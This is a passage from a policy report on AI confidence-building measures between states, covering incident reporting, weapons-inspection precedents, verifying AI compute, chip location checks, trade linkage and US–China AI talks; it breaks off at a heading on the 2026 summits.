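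Trade secrets were not much of an obstacle to an earlier warning. In the passages that Information Age quotes, OpenAI's email explains how the agent got in and what it read, but identifies it only as "an OpenAI model". The most sensitive information in those passages was about Services Australia's own weakness, which OpenAI had described in a message to a general mailbox. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

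Legal liability is harder to deal with. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. It is also considering a criminal offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. However, the review also recommended that the government explore legal protection for those who disclose incidents and near misses, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

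Australia already has "limited use" rules of this kind for cyber attacks. When a victim voluntarily reports an attack to the national cyber agencies, the agencies generally may not use the information for regulatory action against the victim. Regulators can still obtain the same facts by other means, so reporting does not give the victim immunity.

A company that might be prosecuted for an incident has a reason to stay silent about a near miss that nobody else has noticed. A government could reduce this problem by punishing concealment more severely than the incident and by limiting how prosecutors may use a prompt report. If it took part in an international reporting channel, it would also have to decide whether it could pass the report to a foreign government, whose courts would not be bound by its promises to the company. These protections would not help with incidents that the company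 has missed.

Governments that suffer an incident also have secrets to protect. Australia released the recommendations on 10 November but at first withheld the full review, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

### Why chemical firms accepted inspectors and the United States refused biological ones

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 opened thousands of private plants to international inspection. It had to cover civilian industry because many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes, but also to make mustard gas.

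Chemical companies took part while diplomats were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1989 Australia brought governments and chemical companies together at a conference in Canberra, and companies in several countries let officials rehearse inspections at their plants. The negotiators eventually sorted chemicals into three lists by their danger and civilian uses, and set the closest scrutiny for those with few uses outside weapons. An annex on confidentiality requires inspectors to collect only the information they need and sets rules for protecting it.

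The convention also lets a member request a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. In 1984 the United States proposed such inspections with almost no right of refusal. By 1991 it wanted the host to have more control, partly to protect military secrets unrelated to chemicals. British officials had meanwhile tried out such inspections at their own military sites, which helped negotiators work out what a host could safely conceal.

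The result was managed access, under which a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them, and may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. If it refuses full access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

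These protections made it easier for companies to support the convention, but companies also had other reasons. Members would restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out, and the American industry association estimated that its firms could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not ratify. The industry also wanted to distance itself from poison gas, which Iraq had used against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. The United States gave up little militarily by joining, since it had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons.

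Managed access did not remove every fear about secrets. The 1998 US law implementing the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the United States does not let inspectors' samples leave the country for analysis. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Routine industry inspections provide good evidence that firms can tolerate inspectors, but there is no comparable record for challenge inspections, which would test managed access most severely.

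In 1995 negotiators began work on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and by the spring of 2001 they had a draft protocol. It provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and plants, and investigations of suspected violations, and it borrowed managed access and confidentiality rules from the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, saying it would endanger national security and confidential business information while doing little to expose or deter cheating.

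Business secrets are harder to protect in biological inspections than in chemical ones. A drug company's most valuable possession may be a strain of microbe, and an inspector who takes a swab could carry away living cells that a competitor could grow. A chemical sample usually contains far less of what makes a product valuable. American drug companies had also been wary of inspections since 1994, when Russian officials visited Pfizer sites under an arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States.

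The American government also had secrets to protect in biodefence, its research on protection against germ weapons. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a small germ-production plant from commercial parts and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomb. Officials said they wanted to understand what an enemy could do. Declaring such projects might have exposed gaps in American defences, and would have led other countries to ask whether the work was legal.

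Secrecy only partly explains the rejection. European governments that also had large drug industries were prepared to accept the protocol. The Bush administration distrusted multilateral treaties and feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, which several developing countries wanted to loosen. Some of those countries also had reservations about the text, so the protocol might have failed even with American support.

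Inspectors working under the draft might also miss a violation, because a state can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a small sample within weeks, in equipment that vaccine makers use every day. Mahley could therefore object that the visits revealed too much without reliably showing whether a state was cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, deterring cheating required more monitoring than Washington would tolerate.

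Like chemical production, the largest AI training runs need big, costly sites. But a model's weights fit on portable drives, and an engineer can remember an important training method after a single conversation, so a brief visit could be as damaging as a stolen microbe. Covering the machines and switching off the screens would protect those secrets but also hide most of what an inspector came to check.

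### Checking computation without reading it

Researchers are therefore looking for a computing equivalent of the chemical test that shows only whether a listed substance is present. The scheme by Baker and colleagues covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. It draws on the research literature and 18 interviews with experts.

Under this scheme, companies would confidentially declare their large computing clusters and what they used them for. A checker would then have to confirm four things: that the declared work was what actually ran, that this work obeyed the agreed rules, that the known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that there were no large hidden ones. A cheat will exploit whichever check is least likely to catch it. If three of the checks each have a 90 per cent chance of detecting cheating and the fourth has a 30 per cent chance, the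 whole system has only about a 30 per cent chance.

Many CBMs would not need all four. For example, to check a voluntary statement that a model had passed a certain test, a checker would only need to confirm which model took the test and how it scored, without searching for secret data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | What the checker examines | What stays hidden | What is still missing | How a state might evade it |
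|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what a chip ran | Weights, data and code, which remain encrypted | Thoroughly vetted designs built into leading chips | Tampering with chips or exploiting hidden flaws |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The content, if a sealed device analyses it | Suitable taps and a reliable way to match traffic to declared work | Sending data around the tap or disguising the work |
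| Physical sensors and partial re-running | Power use, and whether samples of declared work can be reproduced | Most of the work; the samples stay in a sealed cluster | Accurate power estimates, suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures | Hiding work within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff report | Unrelated secrets, if reports are narrow and private | Protection of staff from their own state | Relying on a few loyal people |
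| Interviews | Whether staff give consistent accounts | Subjects outside the agreed questions | A dependable way to detect lies | Choosing people who lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Only what the target manages to conceal | Evidence that others can check | Concealment and deception |

The first layer relies on two features that some chips already have. Secure boot is meant to let a chip start only with approved system software, which can then keep a record of the chip's work. Confidential Computing processes data in a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. A developer could put an encrypted model into this area, and a foreign institute could add its encrypted test questions. Both would inspect the testing program in advance, and only a signed result would leave the protected area. The UK AI Security Institute has tried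 an early version with Anthropic and OpenMined, a developer of privacy software.

If each test produces only a pass or a fail, 1,000 tests can reveal at most 1,000 bits. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, take up eight trillion bits, so the tests could leak only a tiny fraction of them. But 1,000 well-chosen results could still give a rival a detailed picture of the model's abilities. Confidential Computing therefore protects a company against theft of its weights better than it protects a government that wants to hide how far ahead or behind it is.

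Today's chips are not ready for this job. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the main limitation is scale, because the systems it reviews did not support work spread over several AI chips, and frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. Trust is also a problem, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. China would have to rely on security features from its main rival, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip.

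A network tap avoids some of this problem because both sides could examine the device before installing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Any change in the data produces a different code, and nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the data. The checker would store each hash with the time the traffic passed, and could later ask the company to show that its declared work matched the hashes.

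The checker would not have to store the company's data, and the company could not change the record afterwards. But the record would miss any connection without a tap, and repeating the work exactly is difficult because AI systems can give slightly different results when they run the same task twice. A perfect match would also show only that the company had described its work truthfully, not that the work was allowed.

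A checker using physical sensors does not need to see the traffic at all. Chips draw power in patterns that depend on what they are doing, and a growing body of research, including *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), looks at how to use such signals. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. A related set of recordings includes training hidden inside work declared as ordinary service to users, one of the tricks a checker would have to detect.

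Power readings can also show roughly how much computing a site has done, which can be compared with the amount it declared. But even an estimate accurate to within 5 per cent could miss the work of 5,000 chips at a site with 100,000. Baker and colleagues' scheme would count that as a large operation, and the same margin of error could hide even more at the biggest sites, which have over 100,000 chips.

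The checker would test a declaration by repeating small parts of the work in a sealed cluster that both sides had secured. If a company had falsified 1 per cent of the segments in its training record, a checker that repeated 300 segments chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), while seeing very little of the company's work. But it would catch the company only if the false segment failed the test, and researchers still need better ways to recognise data and code designed to pass it.

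Several imperfect layers of verification can make up for one another's gaps. If three layers each miss half of all violations, and do so for unrelated reasons, only one violation in eight will get past all three. The layers are less likely to fail for unrelated reasons when one government controls the building, the guards and the staff. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI with confidence, but that someone could probably defeat the chip, tap and sensor layers until research advances considerably. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin much sooner, although their value would depend on how freely people in each country can speak.

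### The dispute over chip location checks

Checking where a chip is seems much simpler than checking what it does. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the reply came from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. The main weakness is the key, since anyone who extracted it could answer from another machine.

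Such a check need not reveal anything about the models or data on the chip. American politicians backed it as a way to stop smuggling, after reports that restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China through other countries. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on chips covered by export controls and oblige exporters to report signs of diversion. Representative Bill Foster also wanted a way to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks.

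On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking chips and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate them and shut them down remotely. It told the company to explain any backdoors (hidden ways into the chip) and supply documents. Nvidia denied there were any, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one. China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so the accusation could serve its industrial policy as well as its security.

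Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded to the demands for built-in controls in August, arguing that backdoors and "kill switches", which let someone disable a chip remotely, would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say so, because customers who feared American control could turn to rivals such as Huawei. The security argument is strong against a kill switch but weaker against a location check, which does not need to be able to read data or stop the chip. That distinction may mean little to a Chinese buyer who cannot inspect the design and has heard American legislators ask for both.

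The same location check could serve as a CBM if the United States and China each received readings from the other's declared data centres through a system they ran jointly. If only Washington received the readings, and used them to find chips that China was not supposed to have, the check would be a tool of trade enforcement. China would have good reason to call it espionage if the device worked without the owner's knowledge or collected more than its location. Such a suspicion would be plausible, since Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China.

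Baker and colleagues warn about devices that can both check compliance and enforce it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They also think chip makers might benefit, because reliable checks on how foreign customers use chips might let governments replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules. Location checks could only partly support such a change, since a chip in a permitted country can still do forbidden work for a customer elsewhere.

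By December 2025 Nvidia had developed software that could show customers where their chips were. Installation was voluntary, which addressed some of the fears about hidden controls but also meant that a smuggler could leave the software off.

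## Offering trade and technology in return for restraint and openness

When protecting secrets is not enough to make a CBM worth accepting, another state can offer something in return, such as trade, chips or technical training. It can also threaten to penalize refusal. Both are forms of linkage, which ties agreement on one subject to gains or penalties in another.

### Rewards, threats and who goes first

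Whether an offer is a reward depends on what the recipient expected. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, Baldwin (1971) gives the example of a $100 bonus, which is not a reward to a man who expected $200. A state can also make its offer more attractive by first lowering the other side's expectations. Similarly, a passenger's promise to stop rocking a boat if another agrees to row is attractive only because he has already started rocking it.

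Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. American officials could present looser controls as a reward, because China would get more than the existing rules allow. Chinese officials could compare the offer with what their companies bought before the controls and see it as partly restoring access that Washington had taken away.

A promise is most burdensome to the state that made it when it works, because the state must then deliver the reward, whereas a threat is most burdensome when it fails, because the state must then carry it out or back down. Baldwin therefore expects governments to prefer threats when they think the other side will probably comply, and rewards when they think compliance is less likely. He also suggests that rewards make a state more willing to cooperate on other subjects, while threats can cause lasting resentment. These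 are hypotheses, but they matter for CBMs, which need willing participants. A government that accepts a hotline under pressure can keep to the agreement and still assign someone uninformed to answer it.

Rivals seldom exchange benefits for concessions. Drezner (1999), in *The trouble with carrots*, attributes this partly to timing. The two sides can rarely deliver what they promised simultaneously, so whichever receives its share first can break the deal, and no court will enforce it. A state that expects more disputes with the recipient also worries that providing a benefit now will weaken its position later. This worry is a particular problem for CBMs because they are most useful between states that expect disputes.

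In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. Fuel deliveries began early, but inspections that could have revealed past weapons work were scheduled for years later. Drezner saw signs by late 1998 that North Korea would break the deal. In late 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the fuel deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The reactors were years behind schedule, and North Korea had complained about the delay. Still, the plutonium freeze lasted about eight years.

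A reward also works better when the government offering it can verify what the other state has done. Satellites can often detect a large military exercise that a state didn't announce, but a foreign government can't easily tell whether a state has reported all its AI failures. If it rewarded each report, it might receive many trivial ones and still not hear about the embarrassing ones. It would be safer to reward things it can observe, such as a staffed contact point and regular practice calls.

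Elliott, in a paper for the Tobin Project, an American research organisation, argues that economic promises fail when complying would threaten the target state's security or its leaders' hold on power. Pakistan, for example, turned down American aid that was conditional on not testing nuclear weapons. Rewards are therefore more likely to compensate a state for commercial losses or a modest military disadvantage from a CBM than to persuade it to reveal information that it thinks could make it lose a war.

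### Troop notices, trade and borders at Helsinki

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the best-known case of states negotiating CBMs together with economic and political questions. *The Helsinki Process* (Fry, 1993) describes what each side wanted. The Soviet Union wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders and to give Eastern Europe access to Western goods and technology that the Soviets could not supply. Western European governments wanted people and information to move more freely between East and West. The United States was mainly interested in other negotiations, on nuclear weapons and the size of armies in Europe.

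The two sides linked some issues before the conference began. NATO, the Western military alliance, would not attend until there was an agreement on access to Berlin. The four powers responsible for the city signed one in 1971. In May 1972, the United States agreed to join the conference and the Soviet Union agreed to enter talks on reducing forces. During the negotiations, Western states accepted that nobody would change borders by force, and the Soviet Union then accepted promises on family reunification and freer movement of information.

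The military measures were modest. Under *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975), states would announce their largest exercises at least 21 days ahead and give the purpose, area and number of troops. The Soviet Union had to do so only for exercises within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. Each host decided which observers to invite and what they could see. A document in the Ford Presidential Library records that smaller European countries had pressed for the measures, and that the United States had no major economic aims at the conference.

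Calling Helsinki an exchange of trade for notice of military exercises would therefore be misleading. Its long economic chapters commit no state to a particular purchase or tariff cut. On equal tariff treatment, for example, the signatories only "recognize the beneficial effects" it can have for trade. If a state failed to announce an exercise, the agreement specified no economic benefit for the others to withhold. Morgan (2018), in *The Final Act*, also rejects the familiar account that recognition of borders was exchanged for human rights commitments, and argues that the agreement set rules for changing the status quo rather than making it permanent.

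The package gave states with different priorities a reason to sign the same document, but it let a dispute about one subject damage the others. All the principles had equal weight, so Western governments could treat human rights as seriously as borders. By the first review meeting, which opened in Belgrade in October 1977, Soviet authorities had arrested citizens who were monitoring the agreement. The American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, named persecuted activists, and his Soviet counterpart warned that such attacks could break up the meeting. After five months the delegates produced only a final document with little substance, and the head of the Swiss delegation called the meeting 1 per cent success and 99 per cent failure.

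The delegates at Belgrade agreed to meet again. The next review, in Madrid, took almost three years and led to the Stockholm conference of 1984–86, where states adopted stronger military measures. The regular meetings probably helped the CBMs survive, as did the fact that no rule cancelled promises in one area when a state broke them in another. But without such a rule, governments had little power to use economic benefits to enforce the military promises.

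### Nuclear technology for states that renounced the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, contains a clearer exchange. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, all members promise to share civilian nuclear technology as fully as possible, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament. The treaty is an arms control agreement rather than a CBM, but most proposals to share AI in return for safety commitments are modelled on it.

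The treaty doesn't specify how much technology a member must receive or set a date for disarmament. Members may leave with three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. A country could therefore use civilian help to train its engineers and then withdraw, although it would risk sanctions or attack.

In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) compare such cooperative arrangements with attempts to deny rivals technology altogether. They judge that the nuclear arrangements were weaker than some governments wanted, but more stable and successful than Cold War controls on advanced conventional technology. Denial slowed determined states but seldom stopped them, and it encouraged them to develop their own technology.

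That comparison doesn't show how much the civilian technology contributed, because many countries had little interest in a bomb and some relied on American protection. The two superpowers also shared an interest in stopping their own allies from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they worked together to do so. That shared interest is weaker in AI. Gallagher and colleagues nevertheless consider cooperative management the most feasible approach to AI if governments agree on rules for responsible use.

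### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that relied more on a threat than on a reward. They agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, or knowingly support such theft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, the two sides also promised timely responses to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and planned a high-level meeting twice a year to review those responses. The understanding was voluntary and did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

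Obama had authorised sanctions for serious cyber attacks in April 2015. A week before Xi's visit, he said his administration was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on relations if the dispute continued. He kept the threat open after the talks, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*. China gained little beyond avoiding the sanctions and an ugly dispute during a state visit.

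The security company FireEye then looked for a change in behaviour. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. It found 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) puts the fall in such intrusions over two years at 90 per cent.

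However, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. After the agreement, between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, therefore warned against treating the figures as proof that the deal was working.

There are several other explanations for the fall. Xi was bringing military hacking under central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain. Security companies had published details of Chinese operations, beginning with a widely read report in February 2013. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with commercial espionage. The former prosecutor John Carlin stressed these charges when asked about the fall for MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. The timing fits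 Xi's reforms about as well as it fits Carlin's explanation.

FireEye also counted only the intrusions it detected, mostly through its work for customers. Its analysts thought Chinese operations were becoming more refined, so better concealment may explain some of the apparent fall. Most of the recorded victims were American, which makes it hard to tell whether hackers were responding to American pressure or becoming less active everywhere.

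Both governments reaffirmed the commitments in October 2017, but in 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over China's acquisition of American technology. That December it charged two men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a hacking campaign that had continued into 2018. American officials said this broke the 2015 promise, and China denied it. The tariffs may also have weakened the original bargain, since the threat of economic penalties gave China less reason to comply once it already faced tariffs.

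### What the AI proposals would exchange

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts the nuclear bargain to AI. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group open to most states willing to accept its terms. Members would ensure that frontier models in their territory met common safety standards. They would also help keep dangerous models, and the chips for building them, away from states outside the group.

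The states that expect to gain most from frontier AI would fund the benefits, which for poorer members could include cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity, help adapting models to local needs, training or cash. International experts and other members would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules could lose its membership and with it access to advanced chips and models. The bargain depends on the American group's control of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 per cent of that chain's value. China is trying to build its own supply chain, and if it succeeds, expulsion will matter less.

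Governments have already used access to chips as leverage, though mainly for purposes other than restraint or openness on AI. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025 sorted all countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a few close allies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the rule and the Trump administration's interest in replacing it, and notes that chips might become a bargaining tool in deals with individual countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

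In July 2025 CNAS proposed that the United States continue to develop data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The two states would have to accept security safeguards and would not be able to overtake the United States in computing power. These conditions would protect chips and America's strategic advantage. A government that wanted a confidence-building measure would have to add other conditions, such as a duty to report serious incidents.

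Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the governments of the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Both would contribute and benefit, so neither would be in the position of a poor country accepting aid. But the plan would require them to share the knowledge they are now keenest to protect, and it would end the race only if neither kept a stronger project at home.

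Developing countries usually ask for more basic help with building capacity. At UNIDIR's May 2024 workshop, Puscas heard several participants call for capacity-building to "close the gaps" between states at the forefront of AI and the rest. They argued that it should go further than in earlier UN processes because states need expertise both to negotiate CBMs and to carry them out. Two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on civilian AI, one sponsored by the United States and the other by China, also call for help to developing countries.

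Neither resolution sets an amount any country must pay or makes the help depend on accepting a particular safety measure. Under Drezner's definition, such help is not an inducement, because an inducement needs a clear demand in return. Capacity-building can still make CBMs possible. A country without people who can investigate an AI failure has little to report through an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI failure or misuse.

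### When the technology strengthens the recipient

India showed how a recipient can turn civilian help to military use. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply it with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the reactor's heavy water. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. On 18 May 1974 it carried out what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from the reactor.

India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not break that agreement. The supply deal was at fault because it relied on a vague promise and had no international inspections. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept its trained scientists and the reactor, which ran until 2010. O'Keefe sees the same danger in AI if a state could leave an agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received.

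A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a state receives a benefit worth b each year and then decides whether to comply with a safety measure, at a yearly cost of c. If it cheats, the supplier notices and stops paying from the following year, but the state continues to enjoy a share r of the benefit. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, δ is the weight that it gives to the future. Complying is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total, while cheating is worth b + δrb/(1 − δ). The state therefore does at least as well by complying if

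δ(1 − r) ≥ c/b.

With invented values of 3 for b, 2 for c and 0.9 for δ, the state will comply only if it would lose at least 74 per cent of the benefit when the supplier stopped. If it could keep half, the supplier would have to raise b to about 4.5, and to more than that if cheating took longer to discover.

The benefits in the AI proposals differ widely in how much a recipient could keep.

| Benefit | What the supplier can withdraw | What the recipient keeps |
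|---|---|---|
| Access to a model over a network | All future use | Past answers, which might help it train a copy |
| Computing time in a foreign data centre | All future use | The results of finished work |
| Chips installed in the recipient's country | New deliveries, repairs and software support | Working chips, until they fail or become outdated |
| Model weights | Updates | A working model |
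| Training for officials and engineers | Future courses | Skills |
| Cash | Future payments | Whatever it has already received |

Network access and rented computing are the easiest rewards to withdraw. A supplier can also release them in stages, for example by increasing the amount each year after the recipient passes an inspection or takes part in an incident exercise. Chips are harder to take back, so it would make sense to start with small deliveries. Model weights cannot be taken back once shared, so they are a poor reward for a state that might later become hostile. Training officials to investigate accidents is also irreversible, but this is less worrying because the supplier wants them to keep those skills.

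Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964, offers a precedent for sharing a service without sharing all the equipment behind it. Members could build ground stations and use the satellites, while the United States kept control of the rockets that launched them. But when France and West Germany wanted an American launch for their own Symphonie satellites, the United States insisted that the satellites not compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition helped persuade European governments to build the Ariane rocket.

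A recipient may also worry that the benefit is easy to withdraw. If its hospitals and ministries depend on a foreign model, the supplier could threaten to cut them off during an unrelated dispute. An agreement could reduce this fear by listing the grounds for cutting off access, requiring notice and giving several members a vote. Each protection would also make it slower or harder to punish a country that cheats.

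Staging the exchange helps least between the United States and China. A small shipment of chips is unlikely to persuade a country with a large AI industry to become much more open, and American officials would worry that a large shipment could narrow their lead. The United States could therefore lose more strategically than it gained in safety if it traded chips for a burdensome measure.

### When the trade deal collapses

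Linkage can also let an unrelated dispute block a useful measure. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement that promised lower American tariffs on Soviet goods. Congress then made the lower tariffs conditional on freer emigration, and also limited government loans for trade with the Soviet Union. In January 1975 Moscow refused to put the agreement into effect. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. The decline had begun in 1974, so the failed trade deal was not the only cause, but the conditions had not produced the result Congress wanted.

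A change of government in the country offering the benefits can be just as damaging. The AI diffusion rule lasted about four months, and a foreign government that had reorganised its data centres to qualify for more chips would have had no right to compensation. *Side Payments in World Politics* argues that side payments like these require a binding agreement, which is hard to enforce between states. A treaty or a multi-year contract would be more reliable than an administration's promise, but legislators would have to approve a treaty, and they may want to add conditions.

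Governments could use trade to start a CBM without making it depend on trade to survive. They might announce a hotline and a tariff reduction at the same summit but put them in separate documents, with a clause keeping the hotline open during disputes. Governments would then give up the power to punish a breach by withdrawing the tariff reduction. This approach would therefore suit a hotline, which both sides have reason to keep once it exists, better than a burdensome inspection that one side accepted only for the trade benefits.

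Governments could also offer a reward that is useful only alongside the measure. A government that reports a security flaw could receive help fixing it, or warnings about similar flaws elsewhere. Such help costs little compared with a shipment of chips, and neither side gains much by suspending it during a tariff dispute. But a state that fears exposing a military weakness would probably want more in return.

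### Conditions that look like technology denial

Poorer states often ask whether rich countries are offering something new or attaching conditions to something they could already buy. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters of nuclear equipment formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed common restrictions to prevent civilian exports from being used again to make nuclear explosives. Many developing countries thought the exporters were taking back part of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised. In 2008 the group allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, which still had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty. That decision made it harder to argue that the rewards were for states that had given up nuclear weapons.

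*Chips for Peace* could face the same complaint. O'Keefe compares its early form with CoCom, the Western committee that restricted technology exports to communist countries during the Cold War. A country that now buys chips freely might have to accept new safety rules to keep buying them, which would be a threat by Baldwin's test. O'Keefe acknowledges that many in the global South think the IAEA's aid programmes have fallen short, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

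Denying countries advanced chips might still work for a time, because the chips are difficult to make and come from few suppliers. Gallagher and colleagues are more doubtful that denial would work for software, which spreads easily. If a country can obtain a capable model elsewhere, the threat of exclusion is much less effective, and the offer has to be attractive in itself.

O'Keefe proposes letting the likely recipients lead in deciding which benefits they want and giving them a say in the whole agreement from the beginning. Donors could also provide basic training without conditions and reserve large amounts of computing power for states that accept inspections. A poor country could then join an incident channel without first opening its data centres, while a country seeking thousands of advanced chips would take on duties that matched the risk. Donors would have to accept similar duties,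 since they would have most of the frontier models and probably most of the serious incidents.

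## Keeping US–China risk talks apart from the contest over chips

The United States and China have more often tried separation, which means negotiating risk measures apart from disputes that could block them. Ideally, either government could still warn the other about a dangerous AI failure during a quarrel over tariffs or chips. AI risks have come up in connection with five summits between the two countries' leaders since November 2023. Over the same period, the United States has repeatedly changed its rules on which AI chips Chinese companies may buy, and China has introduced or proposed its own export controls.

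### From Woodside to Lima, 2023–24

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. In its official account of the meeting, the White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. China listed the talks among more than 20 results of the summit. The leaders set no date or agenda for them, and did not announce the pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command that newspapers had predicted.

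Four weeks before Biden and Xi spoke, the United States had tightened its chip export controls to cover processors that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first limits. According to the Chinese readout, Xi told Biden that such measures seriously harmed China's legitimate interests. Biden replied that the United States would still act to stop China using advanced American technology against it.

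American and Chinese officials held their only formal round of AI talks of the Biden years in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials told reporters beforehand that US technology controls were not negotiable. The United States sent Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both specialists in technology policy. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Chinese officials may therefore have seen the meeting as part of the wider relationship at least as much as a technical exchange.

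Both governments called the Geneva talks constructive. The White House said its officials had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese foreign ministry said its own had protested against American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. The ministry added that China wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another round. On the day of the talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including a rise from 25 to 50 per cent on semiconductors.

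The United States could keep chips off its own agenda in Geneva, but it could not stop China from raising them. This did little harm because the meeting was only meant for exchanging views. It would do more harm if China refused to carry out a confidence-building measure until Washington changed its export controls.

Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). China's account contained the same commitment. Washington gave up little by agreeing, since American policy had required a human in such decisions since at least 2022. The leaders did not define human control or say how to verify it. They also did not address the early-warning systems that would inform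 a decision to launch.

Little more than two weeks later, the United States restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement. But regular talks, unlike a statement of this kind, can be suspended. In July 2024, China had stopped separate talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

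### The summits of 2026

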